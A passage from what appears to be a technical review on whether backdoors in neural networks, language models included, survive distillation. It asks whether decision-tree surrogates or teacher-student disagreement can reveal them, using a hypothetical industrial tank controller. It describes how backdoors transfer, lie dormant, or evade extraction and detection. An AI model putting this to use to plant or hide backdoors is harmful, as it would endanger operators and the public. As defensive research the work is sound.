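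With clean images, no trigger succeeded more than 11.1% of the time in the student. With the other methods, between three and eight of the ten triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, depending on the method. The detailed figures for one of the two generating methods show how much the triggers differed:

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
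| BadNets, grid patch | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Trojan, 3×3 square | 98.7% | 1.7% | 96.8% |
| Trojan, watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% |
| Trojan, 8×8 square | 99.6% | 9.3% | 57.2% |
| BadNets, square patch | 97.8% | 9.1% | 37.8% |
| Clean-label | 94.3% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| Invisible, few pixels | 99.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Invisible, spread out | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
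| SIG | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |

The backdoor can survive when a generator produces training inputs by searching for disagreement between the student and teacher. A student that starts without the backdoor disagrees with its teacher most strongly on triggered inputs, so the generator can end up producing something like the trigger. The student then learns the teacher's response to it.

The photograph patches are harder to explain, since they contained no trigger and the teacher played no part in choosing them. The backdoor still worked in the student 99.6% of the time with the grid patch and 100% with the watermark. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's soft outputs, which may carry information about the backdoor even on inputs without the trigger. They also point out that the watermark looks like random noise, which some of the altered patches may have resembled. If so, the trigger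 region is larger than the exact trigger, and e was never zero.

The results also depended on the networks. With a deeper teacher, the grid patch succeeded only 4.6% of the time in the student. Hong and colleagues' countermeasure suppresses suspicious-looking queries and later trains the student against possible triggers. It lowered every rate above 20% in the last column to at most about a third of its earlier value, but reduced clean accuracy by 3 to 11 points across the ten triggers.

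An operator without logs might query the tank controller with readings drawn uniformly from the whole sensor range. Each query then has a 6.25 in a million chance of landing in the box, so 100,000 queries have a 54% chance of missing it, compared with 90% for states from normal operation. A generator that searched for inputs where the student and teacher disagree could be much more likely to hit the box, because they would differ most there once the student matched the teacher elsewhere.

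### How much exposure is enough?

The bound e · M limits how much the backdoor can contribute to the loss, but it doesn't prevent the student from learning it. Once the student has nearly eliminated its other errors, even a tiny contribution can make up most of the remaining loss. For the tank, this happens when the student's typical error in ordinary states falls below 0.06 percentage points of valve travel.

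In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one). *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on four teacher-student pairs of language models, using a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. When only 0.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger, the attack succeeded in 31.7% to 71.7% of cases, depending on the pair.

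At 2%, they compared on-policy distillation with three conventional methods in which the student learns from fixed responses. The teacher and the student were both Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model:

| Method | Harmful answers with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Fixed responses, text only | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Fixed responses, full probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% |
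| Fixed responses, same loss as on-policy | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The on-policy method and the last one minimize the same measure of difference, so the extra transfer seems to come from using the student's own responses. The backdoor transferred even when Fu and colleagues discarded every harmful response before the teacher scored it.

Another of their tests supports the idea that exposure is what matters. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger and averaged the teacher's log-probabilities over each pair, so that the student received the same guidance for both. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. Without the averaging, the student had learned the backdoor from the difference between the teacher's responses to prompts with and without the trigger.

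A small share of triggered queries therefore does not by itself protect the student. But 0.5% is 5,000 times the tank's share, and even the 0.025% of poisoned states in Kiourti and colleagues' Atari experiments is 250 times the tank's share. So it is unclear whether a student would learn the thirty or so triggered states in a year of the tank's log or treat them as noise.

Some controller methods collect their states by running the student, as on-policy distillation does. The language-model results are a reason to measure how often the student's own trajectories enter suspicious regions, instead of assuming that the rate matches the plant's log. They don't show that collecting states this way would be riskier for a controller.

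### Triggers assembled from common parts

A trigger can also be rare as a whole while its parts are common. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. They began with six earlier backdoors whose trigger words appear in about 1% of the distillation instructions or not at all. These backdoors succeeded 10% to 93% of the time in the teachers and less than 6% of the time in the students.

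Differences between the teachers may explain why Fu and colleagues got substantial transfer with triggers in only 0.5% of prompts. Their teachers obeyed the trigger at least 85% of the time, while five of De Muri and colleagues' six teachers obeyed it less than 40% of the time. A student also learns much less from a trigger word in a harmless instruction than from the same word in a harmful request.

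De Muri and colleagues then tested triggers made of several words that are each common in the distillation data but rarely occur together. They used two planted behaviors, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The students gave the planted response at these rates:

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with / without trigger | French answers, with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
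| Qwen2.5 7B to 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama2 7B to Llama2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

Distillation damaged the Qwen and Mistral students' safety training in general rather than giving them a selective backdoor. The Qwen student showed the strongest apparent transfer of the harmful behavior, giving harmful answers 63.3% of the time with the trigger, but it also gave them 45.3% of the time without it. In the Mistral student, the trigger made no difference to the rate of harmful answers. The French results are much clearer, with differences of 48 to 65 percentage points between the rates with and without the trigger.

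De Muri and colleagues also varied how many distillation examples contained at least one of the trigger words. Transfer was stronger with more of these examples, and most of it came from examples with exactly one trigger word. A single word apparently shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the planted response, and these small shifts add up in the student when all the words occur together.

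The tank's trigger has a similar structure, because each of its four bands contains ordinary readings. If the operator draws readings uniformly from the sensor ranges, about 19% of states have at least one reading in its band. About 475 states in a million have exactly three readings in their bands, 76 times as many as have all four. If the controller opens the valve a little further in those states, a student could learn this tendency without training on any state inside the box, where all four readings are in their bands. It is uncertain whether the student would then open the valve fully inside the box. The controller might also change its behavior only at the edge of the box, which would leave the student no such tendency to learn from states outside it.

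### Backdoors that affect clean outputs

The claim that a clean record cannot teach the backdoor depends on the backdoor changing nothing outside the trigger region. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) tested backdoors designed to violate this condition. The students had different architectures from the teacher and trained on clean images that the attacker had never used. Across three student designs and three distillation methods, the attack succeeded 61% to 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 98.5% on a set of 50 ImageNet classes.

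Networks without a backdoor chose the attacker's class on fewer than 6% of triggered images, so the trigger's success in the students was not due to a general weakness of image classifiers. Even a plain white patch, the kind of trigger that distillation usually removes, succeeded 75% to 91% of the time in students of a teacher prepared this way.

Wang and Zhao suppose that the backdoor is entangled with the normal task and subtly influences the teacher's outputs on clean images. They suggest that conventional backdoors have almost no such influence, so the student has nothing to learn them from. This explanation fits the results, and Hinton and colleagues saw something similar when a student learned to recognize handwritten threes without being shown any. But the attack success rates don't show which features of the clean outputs carry the backdoor.

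This exception is the most troubling for a defender. Even if the operator could confirm that the log doesn't contain the trigger, the student might still acquire the backdoor. A controller may be less exposed than a classifier because it returns one valve position per state instead of a probability for every class, which gives the student less information per output. But the operator may record millions of outputs, which could offset this.

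Shared starting weights open a related channel. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model can pass a trait to a student through seemingly unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers, but that the effect did not appear when the two started from different base models. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher and student both start from weights w₀, and the teacher then moves by a small amount δ. For a network with a single output, let g(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights at w₀. On input x the two outputs differ by approximately g(x)·δ, and one step on the squared error, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

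Δ = 2η · (g(x)·δ) · g(x), so that Δ·δ = 2η · (g(x)·δ)² ≥ 0.

The step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever x is, so training on an input unrelated to the trait can still move the student toward a network that has it. If the student starts from unrelated weights, δ has no particular meaning for it and the argument fails. The calculation holds only for small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will transfer to the student. A weight that affects only the response to the trigger has a zero entry in g(x) for every clean x, so training on clean inputs doesn't change it.

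In the experiments, shared weights weren't enough for a backdoor to transfer to the student. De Muri and colleagues distilled the six earlier backdoors from Llama2 teachers into a Llama2 student, and almost nothing transferred. They also note that in the experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher's data already carried the trait in some form, whereas a backdoor doesn't show until the trigger appears. Shared weights aren't necessary either, since Wang and Zhao's backdoors transferred to students with different architectures from their teachers.

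### Backdoors that appear only in the student

In all of these cases, the teacher's backdoor is active. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger that does almost nothing in the teacher but works in the student after distillation on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 1.5% of the time in a ResNet50 teacher and 77% to 99.9% of the time in its students. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 2.1% for the teacher and 53% to 92% for the students. Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the network, found no backdoor in the ResNet50 teacher.

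Wang and Zhao argue that the trigger is a perturbation that already misleads ordinary networks and that the teacher has merely learned to resist it, so this is not really a backdoor. They built a simplified version of the attack and varied the trigger's strength. The attack worked on the student more than half the time only when the trigger was strong enough to make a network without a backdoor predict the attacker's class about 88 percentage points more often. With a trigger that ordinary networks resist, the attack worked on the student only about 2% of the time.

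When Chen and colleagues replaced their trigger with a plain white patch, the attack also succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time in the students. But their full method was clearly more effective than a version that didn't simulate distillation. In one student, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with the simulation and 31% without it. The trigger's general ability to mislead networks seems necessary, though it may not fully explain the attack's success.

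The support argument explains this case well. The teacher's resistance to the trigger appears only on triggered inputs, so clean data do not pass it on to the student. The student loses it in the same way that another student loses a backdoor, or a tank controller loses its response to a pressure surge. A teacher passing a security test is therefore no evidence that its student is safe.

Wang and Zhao raise the same objection to an earlier attack from 2021 that was supposed to survive distillation. In their re-implementation, the attack's trigger made CIFAR-10 networks with no backdoor choose the attacker's class 85% to 97% of the time. Reports of surviving backdoors are therefore hard to interpret unless they include the trigger's effect on a network that never had a backdoor.

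### What the conditions would mean for a controller

All of the survival results come from image classifiers or language models. The last column of the table is inferred from these results, and no experiment on a controller supports it.

| Condition | Measured result | For a controller (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger outside the queries, no effect on other outputs | Below 1% in students (Lee and colleagues) | The planted command is lost, but the new one in that region could also be dangerous |
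| Trigger occurs naturally in clean data | 95% to 99% in same-family students (Lee and colleagues) | Normal logs could teach the backdoor if the plant visits the trigger region often enough |
| Synthetic or out-of-distribution queries | Over 90% for three to eight of ten triggers (Hong and colleagues) | Random or searched states may reach triggers that the plant's own log would miss |
| Small share of triggered queries, on-policy | 32% to 72% at a 0.5% share (Fu and colleagues) | A rare trigger is not automatically harmless, but the effect at one in a million is unknown |
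| Trigger made of common parts | 50% to 69% for French answers (De Muri and colleagues) | A combination of ordinary readings might pass even if the full combination never occurs in the log |
| Backdoor influences clean outputs | 61% to 99.9% (Wang and Zhao) | A log without the trigger does not guarantee a student without the backdoor |
| Shared starting weights | Traits pass through unrelated data (Cloud and colleagues) | The student should start from new random weights, not from the supplier's base model |
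| Dormant in the teacher, active in the student | About 2% in teachers, 53% to 99.9% in students (Chen and colleagues) | The operator has to test the student itself, even if the original controller passed every test |

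## Can a readable surrogate reveal a backdoor, or does it leave it out?

A readable surrogate, such as a decision tree, shows a backdoor only if enough of the states in its training data contain the trigger, the tree has room for a separate branch for those states, and a reader recognizes that branch as wrong. A tree of the tank controller could meet none of these conditions and still match the controller in 99.9999% of normal operating states. No one seems to have published a test of whether trees extracted from policies with known backdoors show those backdoors.

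### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER, the extraction method that Bastani and colleagues proposed, copies a network's policy into a decision tree over several rounds. One round is not enough because a tree that has seen only the network's own runs makes small mistakes, and these lead to states for which it has no examples. VIPER therefore also collects states from the tree's runs and records what the network would have done there. Each round has five steps:

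1. Run a policy several times and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network itself, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Add the labeled states to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this collection, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
5. Fit a decision tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one threshold at a time and always picks the one that helps most at that point.

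After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in cross-validation. The cost in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward for taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the same estimate for the network's own action. If one wrong push would drop a balanced pole, w(s) is large. If every action leads to the same result, w(s) is zero and the state never enters the training set. For networks that output action probabilities instead of values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as Q.

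These weights keep the trees small. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that, for a closely related algorithm, the student's total reward falls short of the network's by at most about T · ε, where T is the number of steps in a run and ε is the average weighted training error. The proof doesn't strictly cover trees, because they lack a mathematical property it depends on. The bound also applies only to reward, so a tree can satisfy it without reproducing every action.

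In a small artificial task from the same paper, a policy that always moves left disagrees with the expert in only one state but receives no reward, while a policy that always moves right disagrees in all but one state and receives almost the full reward. High fidelity to the expert therefore doesn't rule out a disastrous difference, even without an attacker.

### What the trees made it possible to verify

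VIPER's main purpose is verification. A tree is a list of thresholds, so a solver can check a property for every possible state instead of testing a sample.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Verified property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 | Robustness at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200.0 | 200.0 | Pole stays up for the first ten steps |
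| Half Cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

Robustness here means how far the readings can change before the action changes. Computing it for the Pong tree took under three seconds per state. On a separately trained network, a neural network verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The cart-pole proof took 1.5 seconds but relies on a linear approximation of the physics.

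In toy Pong, a simplified game with one paddle and a wall, the tree had played perfectly in 50 test runs, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top of the tree to correct it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the fault.

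The tree had this fault, but the original network did not. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network has other faults. So the proof for the repaired tree doesn't apply to the network. This is fine for someone who deploys the tree, but someone inspecting the network has to check each finding from the tree against the network.

An inspector can easily check a suspicious branch of the tree by giving the network a few states from that branch and looking at the commands it outputs. This check doesn't work for a missing branch, because the tree doesn't indicate which states to test.

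### Trees for valve positions

Because valve positions are continuous, several parts of VIPER have to change. The tree becomes a regression tree, with thresholds chosen to reduce the squared error and an average command at each leaf (the end of a branch). The Half Cheetah tree in the table is also a regression tree, and it is probably so large partly because it has to approximate smooth changes in the command with many small steps.

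A leaf can also contain a linear formula instead of a constant. Bastani and colleagues built a cart-pole tree of this type with only three nodes and proved that it returns the system to balance from a small region around the upright position. But they had the tree imitate a conventional controller instead of the neural network, because the network kept the pole up without being stable in the strict sense.

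The cost weights must also change, because the valve position is continuous and the minimum can't be taken over a finite list. An operator could approximate the minimum by evaluating Q at, say, 21 positions from closed to open. If the controller returns only a position, without values or probabilities, the simplest choice is to weight all states equally, as the calculations below do.

Averaging makes a backdoor easier to miss. If 49 of a leaf's 50 training states have a command of 40% and one has the attacker's command of 100%, the leaf's command is 41.2%, which wouldn't look odd to anyone reading the tree.

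### How many queries does it take?

People usually set a minimum leaf size to keep leaves from depending on a handful of examples. With a minimum of 50 states, for example, the tree can have a leaf that contains only the backdoor if at least 50 training states lie in the trigger box.

Queries drawn uniformly from the sensor ranges land in the box 6.25 times in a million, so 100,000 queries produce about 0.6 hits on average. Averaging 50 hits takes 50 / 0.00000625 = 8 million queries. With that many, the chance of getting at least 50 hits is about half, and raising it to 95% takes about 10 million queries.

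Eight million queries are not many for a computer. At an assumed rate of one million commands per second, the controller would answer them in eight seconds. The trouble is that the number grows by a factor of 20 with each further reading that the trigger constrains to a 5% band:

| Readings in the trigger | Expected hits in 100,000 queries | Queries for 50 expected hits | Time at a million per second |
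|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 | Under a second |
| 2 | 250 | 20,000 | Under a second |
| 3 | 12.5 | 400,000 | Under a second |
| 4 | 0.6 | 8 million | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 0.002 | 3.2 billion | 53 minutes |
| 8 | 0.000004 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 512 trillion | 16 years |

Narrower bands also increase the number of queries needed. With four readings and bands of 1% instead of 5%, the operator would need 5 billion queries. Sensors that the trigger ignores don't change these numbers. However, the operator doesn't know how many readings the trigger uses or how wide its bands are, so no number of queries is certain to be enough.

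The minimum leaf size raises these query counts by a factor of 50. An operator who examined the recorded commands directly would need only one query that hits the trigger, which takes 160,000 uniform queries on average for the tank. The operator could then query the controller many times around that state. But a single odd command stands out only if the commands in neighboring states are similar, as they are for the tank.

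### Where the states come from

Uniform queries are one option among several, and the source of the states matters more than their number.

| Source of states | Share in the trigger box | States for 50 expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 in a million | 50 million (19 months) |
| Uniform over the sensor ranges | 6.25 in a million | 8 million |
| Tampered simulator, trigger in 1% of states | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |

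Normal logs are a poor source of trigger states because, according to *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, in-distribution triggers rely on conditions that are exceedingly rare in natural operation. A year of the tank's log has about 31 states in the box, too few for a leaf of their own. At best, the tree could put them in a leaf with 19 ordinary states, which would give an average command of about 77%. A careful reader would still find that command strange, but the tree-building algorithm might not make such a leaf. VIPER's own runs would probably add few states in the box, since a tree without the backdoor keeps the tank in ordinary states.

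The simulator that planted the backdoor may be a much better source of triggered states than the plant's log, since Rathbun and colleagues' simulators produced the trigger in 1% of states in three tasks. Running VIPER in the original training simulator might therefore expose a backdoor that would not show up in the log for years. The attacker could prevent this by replacing the simulator with a clean version after training. The runs would also look normal except for the recorded commands, because the tampered simulator carries out an ordinary action when the policy chooses the attacker's action in a triggered state.

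A directed search can also find triggered states. *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds sequences of inputs step by step and spends most of its trials on beginnings that have scored well. A sequence's score is how much reward it makes the suspect policy lose, so the defender only needs to run the policy, not see its weights. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) also treats the search for a trigger as an optimization problem, in an environment free of the attack.

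Such searches work best if the score starts to change as the inputs approach the trigger. The tank controller may behave normally until the fourth reading enters its band, in which case a search could be hardly better than random queries. If the valve opens slightly when three readings are in their bands, the search can use that change as a guide. The operator could add any states the search finds to the tree's training data.

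### Cost weights from a suspect source

VIPER's weights depend on V and Q, which come from the suspect policy. This is harmless for a network without a backdoor, but it lets an attacker influence which states the tree learns from.

The influence may help the inspector. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors by adding false records to a training set. These records gave a high reward to a bad action in a triggered state. A network trained on them is likely to overestimate the value of the attacker's action, so V(s) and w(s) are high in triggered states. If the weight in the tank's box were 100 times the normal one, the 31 states from a year's log would appear about 3,100 times in a resampled training set of the same size. They would easily fill a leaf of 50, although all would be copies of the same 31 states.

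But an attacker who supplies the value estimates along with the policy can also make them equal for all actions inside the box. VIPER then gives every triggered state zero weight and drops it from the training set, no matter how many such states the queries have found. An inspector can avoid this by weighting all states equally, which makes the tree larger, or by estimating the values independently in a trusted simulator.

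Distorted value estimates can themselves be evidence of a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the example of a backdoored agent that assigns a high value to walking into lava. It describes a detector that measures how sensitive an agent is to small changes in clean states and passes the results to a classifier trained on agents with and without known backdoors. Unlike a tree, this detector needs no triggered states from the suspect agent, but it must be trained on a collection of comparable agents, which few plant operators would have.

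### Does the tree have room?

Even with 50 triggered states in the data, the tree may still not have a leaf for them. The tank's box has a lower and an upper limit for each of four readings, so separating it from the states around it takes eight thresholds. If the controller otherwise always commanded 40%, the smallest tree with the backdoor would have 17 nodes. VIPER's three-node cart-pole tree has one threshold, so a tree of that size couldn't represent the box.

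CART makes the problem worse because it adds thresholds one at a time without looking ahead, and nearly all of the benefit of representing the backdoor comes from the last two thresholds. Suppose the training data are 8 million uniform queries with 50 hits, and the box lies in the middle of each sensor's range. Leaving the backdoor out adds 50 × 0.6² = 18 to the total squared error. A threshold at the upper edge of one band separates 4.2 million states, including all 50 hits, from 3.8 million others. This reduces the error by only about 0.0001, because the 50 hits barely change the average of 4.2 million states. Once the tree has confined three readings to their bands, about 1,000 states are left, and two more thresholds remove about 17 of the 18.

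CART also has to choose between the first thresholds toward the box and thresholds that capture ordinary variation in the commands. If the commands typically differ from their average by one percentage point, this variation contributes 800 to the total squared error. A threshold that explains a thousandth of it reduces the error by 0.8, about 8,000 times as much as the first threshold toward the box. CART will therefore fit the normal behavior in fine detail before it isolates the backdoor, unless thresholds for normal behavior happen to fall near the edges of the box.

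An operator can let the tree grow until its leaves reach the minimum size. With 8 million states and at least 50 per leaf, it could have up to 160,000 leaves. A tree that large might contain the backdoor, but nobody could read all of it. A tree limited to a few dozen nodes would be readable but would almost certainly leave the backdoor out.

### Would a reader recognize the branch?

If the tree does have a leaf for the box, its rule would be something like "if the level, outflow, temperature and supply pressure all lie in these narrow bands, open the valve fully." An engineer would probably question that rule in a tree with 20 leaves. In a tree with thousands, the leaf would be one of many narrow ones, and some of the others would also have odd commands because of fitting errors.

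A simple program, rather than a person, can check the surrogate. It can list every leaf in which the valve is more than 90% open although the level is already normal, and it would find the backdoor in well under a second. But someone has to think of the right rule and know the process well enough to tell a bad command from a sensible but unusual one. For example, low supply pressure might be a good reason to open the valve fully.

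A summary of a tree is less useful for finding a backdoor than the tree itself. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) interpreted a tree for a fighting game by counting which input mattered most in each of ten thousand decisions. This count describes normal play well, but it would usually miss a branch that the controller uses once in a million decisions.

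A single bad command can also look normal. In the two-player games of *PolicyCleanse*, a triggered policy was hard to recognize at the first step, but the difference showed in the total reward after about 40 steps. Similarly, opening the valve for one second does not damage the tank.

For the same reason, a formal proof could miss the backdoor even if the tree contains it. An operator might use a solver to prove that the tank never overfills. If the model of the plant assumes correct sensor readings, the open valve raises the level out of its band, the command returns to normal, and the proof succeeds. The solver would find the attack only if the model allowed the readings to differ from the tank's true state. Robustness is a better property to check, because just outside the box, a tiny change in one reading moves the command from 40% to 100%.

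### Would a more faithful extraction method help?

Some researchers have criticized VIPER for caring too much about reward and too little about matching the network. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER's loss favors actions with high reward and never measures similarity to the network explicitly. On one combat task in the game StarCraft II, they report, the success rate of the explanations from existing methods fell to about 40%. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward during extraction:

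R = U − η · (π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))²

U is the usual discounted reward, π(a|s) and π̃(a|s) are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to action a in state s, and η sets the size of the penalty.

Li, Yu and colleagues raise a related concern that VIPER trains on states from the tree's own runs, and these affect the tree's structure even though the network might never encounter some of them. Their method, Dpic, uses only the network's runs and chooses thresholds by how much reward each action would gain or lose. In Pong, with trees of at most 80 nodes, Dpic performed about as well as VIPER and visited states much more like the network's. The distance between the tree's and the network's state distributions was 0.087 for Dpic and 0.345 for VIPER, where zero means no difference. A version of VIPER that used only the network's runs was about as close as Dpic but scored −7.6 instead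 of 21, so visiting similar states to the network doesn't guarantee good play either.

Both methods should explain normal behavior better, but neither is likely to help with a rare trigger. The penalty in Liu and colleagues' formula is an average over the states a policy visits, so, as with the distillation loss, the tank's box contributes almost nothing to it, at most a millionth of η. Dpic's restriction to the network's own runs may even be a disadvantage, since an inspector needs states that rarely occur in normal operation.

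Selecting trees by reward can also hide the backdoor from an inspector. If VIPER's test runs contain the trigger and the simulator responds realistically, a tree that reproduces the backdoor gets a lower reward than one that leaves it out, so choosing the tree with the highest reward discards the evidence. This helps an operator who wants a safe replacement for the controller, but an inspector should keep the trees from all rounds and compare them.

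### Experiments on policies with known backdoors

Several papers propose or test explanation methods for backdoored policies, though none of them seems to involve a readable surrogate of the whole policy.

Gong and colleagues make the most direct proposal for detecting backdoors by explaining a model's decisions. They planted backdoors in agents for three simulated robots and a simulated car by altering 10% of the training data. For the robots, the trigger was a change in one body part's velocity readings, which is closer to a plant's sensor data than an image patch is. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method, flagged only 2 of the 36 backdoored agents. In an appendix on possible defenses, Gong and colleagues suggest that explanations could reveal unusual patterns, either by showing which small input changes lead to a different action or by giving reasons for individual decisions.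 They did not test either type, so the proposal is not evidence that interpretability works against backdoors.

Some of their agents learned by behavior cloning, which fits a network to recorded actions much as extraction fits a tree. When the trigger appeared for 20 time steps, these agents' returns fell by 59.9% on average. Fitting a model to recorded actions can thus reproduce a backdoor well if a tenth of the records contain it. But the share in the tank's log is 100,000 times smaller, and a small tree has far less capacity than a network.

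*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether a readable surrogate can reveal a backdoor. It used explanations to recover triggers from backdoored policies. It first ran the suspect agent in an environment where the trigger sometimes appeared. A model then identified the steps that contributed most to each failed run. For those steps, a second method looked for the smallest set of inputs that was enough to produce the agent's action, and *SHINE* took the average values of these inputs as the trigger. Twenty failed runs were enough to recover the trigger. Across seven games, the recovered triggers matched the real ones with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match.

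These results are encouraging about recognition, but they depend on the trigger having already appeared. Even in the hardest test, the trigger was present in about 10% of steps. Yuan and colleagues describe their method as a postmortem defense, which starts after an attacker has used the backdoor. For Atari-style attacks, the method also discards any candidate trigger that covers more than a small share of the inputs, such as 5%. The tank's trigger involves all four readings, so the operator would have to switch that filter off.

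*BehaviorGuard* (2026) compared this method with others and confirmed that it restores patch-like triggers accurately, but found that it struggled with complex sequences of moves in competitive games. Yuan and colleagues had reported scores of 0.93 to 0.98 in such games, where the trigger was an opponent standing still for a few steps, so the complexity of the trigger may explain the difference. Sequences would also be a problem for trees. If a controller has a memory and responds to a pattern of readings over several minutes, a tree that receives only the current readings can't represent the trigger.

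After an attack, the tank's operator would have a much better chance of extracting a useful tree. If the attacker held the false readings in the box for a minute and the log recorded them as the controller received them, the log would contain 60 triggered states, enough for a leaf of 50. The operator could also query the controller around those states to find the edges of the box.

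## Can the disagreement between the original and its student expose the backdoor?

The disagreement can expose the backdoor if the student has lost it and the comparison includes inputs that contain the trigger. Examining only the student would be misleading, but the student also shows how the original would behave in the trigger region without the backdoor. If the original behaves very differently there, an inspector knows where to look for the backdoor. Researchers have tested such comparisons on image classifiers. There seems to be no published test on a backdoored controller, so the procedure for the tank below combines methods developed for other purposes.

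### Comparing two classifiers

In *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, Yoshida and Fujino (2020) proposed not only removing the backdoor but also using the student to find the images that the attacker tampered with. The user runs the original training set through both the backdoored network and the student. On a tampered image, the backdoored network gives the class the attacker chose, while the student usually gives another, so the user flags the images that the two classify differently.

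The usefulness of such a list depends on how often the networks differ on tampered images and on clean ones. The ImageNet results of Lee and colleagues allow a rough estimate of both rates. Their BadNets trigger worked 99.11% of the time in the teacher and 0.11% in the student, so the two networks would differ on about 99% of tampered images. But the teacher classified 76.5% of clean images correctly and the students at most 71.0%, so they must also differ on at least 5.5% of clean images. In a training set of a million images with 1% tampered, the user would flag about 9,900 tampered images and at least 54,000 clean ones, so at most about 15% of the list would be tampered.

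Sorting the list by the suspect network's chosen class would make the attack obvious. The clean photographs would be spread over 1,000 classes, about 54 in each, while all 9,900 tampered ones would be in the attacker's class. The same method should work for a controller, since states that trigger the same backdoor resemble each other and ordinary errors are more scattered.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, measured a related comparison that uses two altered copies of the suspect network M. They fine-tune the first copy, M′, on a small clean set with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. They fine-tune the second, B, on the same images with deliberately wrong labels and a low learning rate. B forgets how to classify ordinary pictures but still responds to the trigger, the effect that BeDKD later used to find poisoned texts. For an input x that M assigns to class y, the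 score is

score(x) = (confidence of M′ in y) / (confidence of B in y)

A triggered image gets a low score, because M′ tends to disagree with M while B agrees. On CIFAR-10 with the WaNet trigger, a threshold on this score caught more than 97% of triggered images and rejected fewer than 1% of clean ones. The second copy, B, helps because a disagreement between M and M′ alone could be an ordinary mistake, and on a clean image B would agree with M only by chance.

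A false-alarm rate of 1% is good for an image filter, but a controller that makes one decision a second would have 864 false alarms a day at that rate. A controller needs a much lower rate. A larger gap between normal and triggered commands may make that possible.

### Where the triggered inputs come from

On inputs without the trigger, a good student agrees with the original whether or not there is a backdoor. The inspector therefore needs triggered inputs without knowing the trigger, and there are three main places to get them:

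| Source | Triggered states for the tank | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 10,000 per million, if the attacker put the trigger in 1% of states | Buyers rarely receive the data, and the supplier could remove the triggered records |
| Plant log | About 31 a year | The student may have learned from the same states |
| Uniform search of the sensor ranges | One per 160,000 queries | Each further reading in the trigger multiplies the queries by 20 |

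The training data are the best source if they are complete. A supplier who planted the backdoor could remove the triggered states before handing the data over, but a supplier who got the simulator or data from someone else might pass those states on without knowing it.

The operator needs the plant log both to train the student and to screen for disagreements, and these uses can conflict. If the student trains on all 31.5 million states and learns the original's response to the thirty or so triggered ones, the two will agree on the states where the inspector needs them to differ. The operator can avoid this by training on a small part of the log and screening the rest. A random sample of 100,000 states has a 90% chance of containing no triggered state, and a single one would probably have little effect on the student. The remaining 31.4 million states would still contain nearly all of the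 triggered ones.

A smaller training sample makes the student less accurate, so its ordinary disagreements with the original grow. The tank's operator can accept some loss of accuracy because the backdoor changes the command by 60 points. But the sample should cover the whole year, because a student trained on one quiet day would disagree with the original in every season or operating mode missing from its training data.

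### A procedure for a controller

An operator who has the suspect controller T and a student S could proceed in five steps:

1. Define the disagreement between the two commands.
2. Measure it in ordinary operation and set a threshold.
3. Screen the log, and the training data if available.
4. Search for further states with a large disagreement.
5. Examine the states found, and decide whether the process explains the original's command.

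For a single valve, the disagreement in state s is simply

D(s) = |T(s) − S(s)|

in percentage points of valve travel. For a controller with several outputs, the operator could divide each difference by its ordinary size and take the largest, so that good agreement on nine valves doesn't hide a fault in the tenth.

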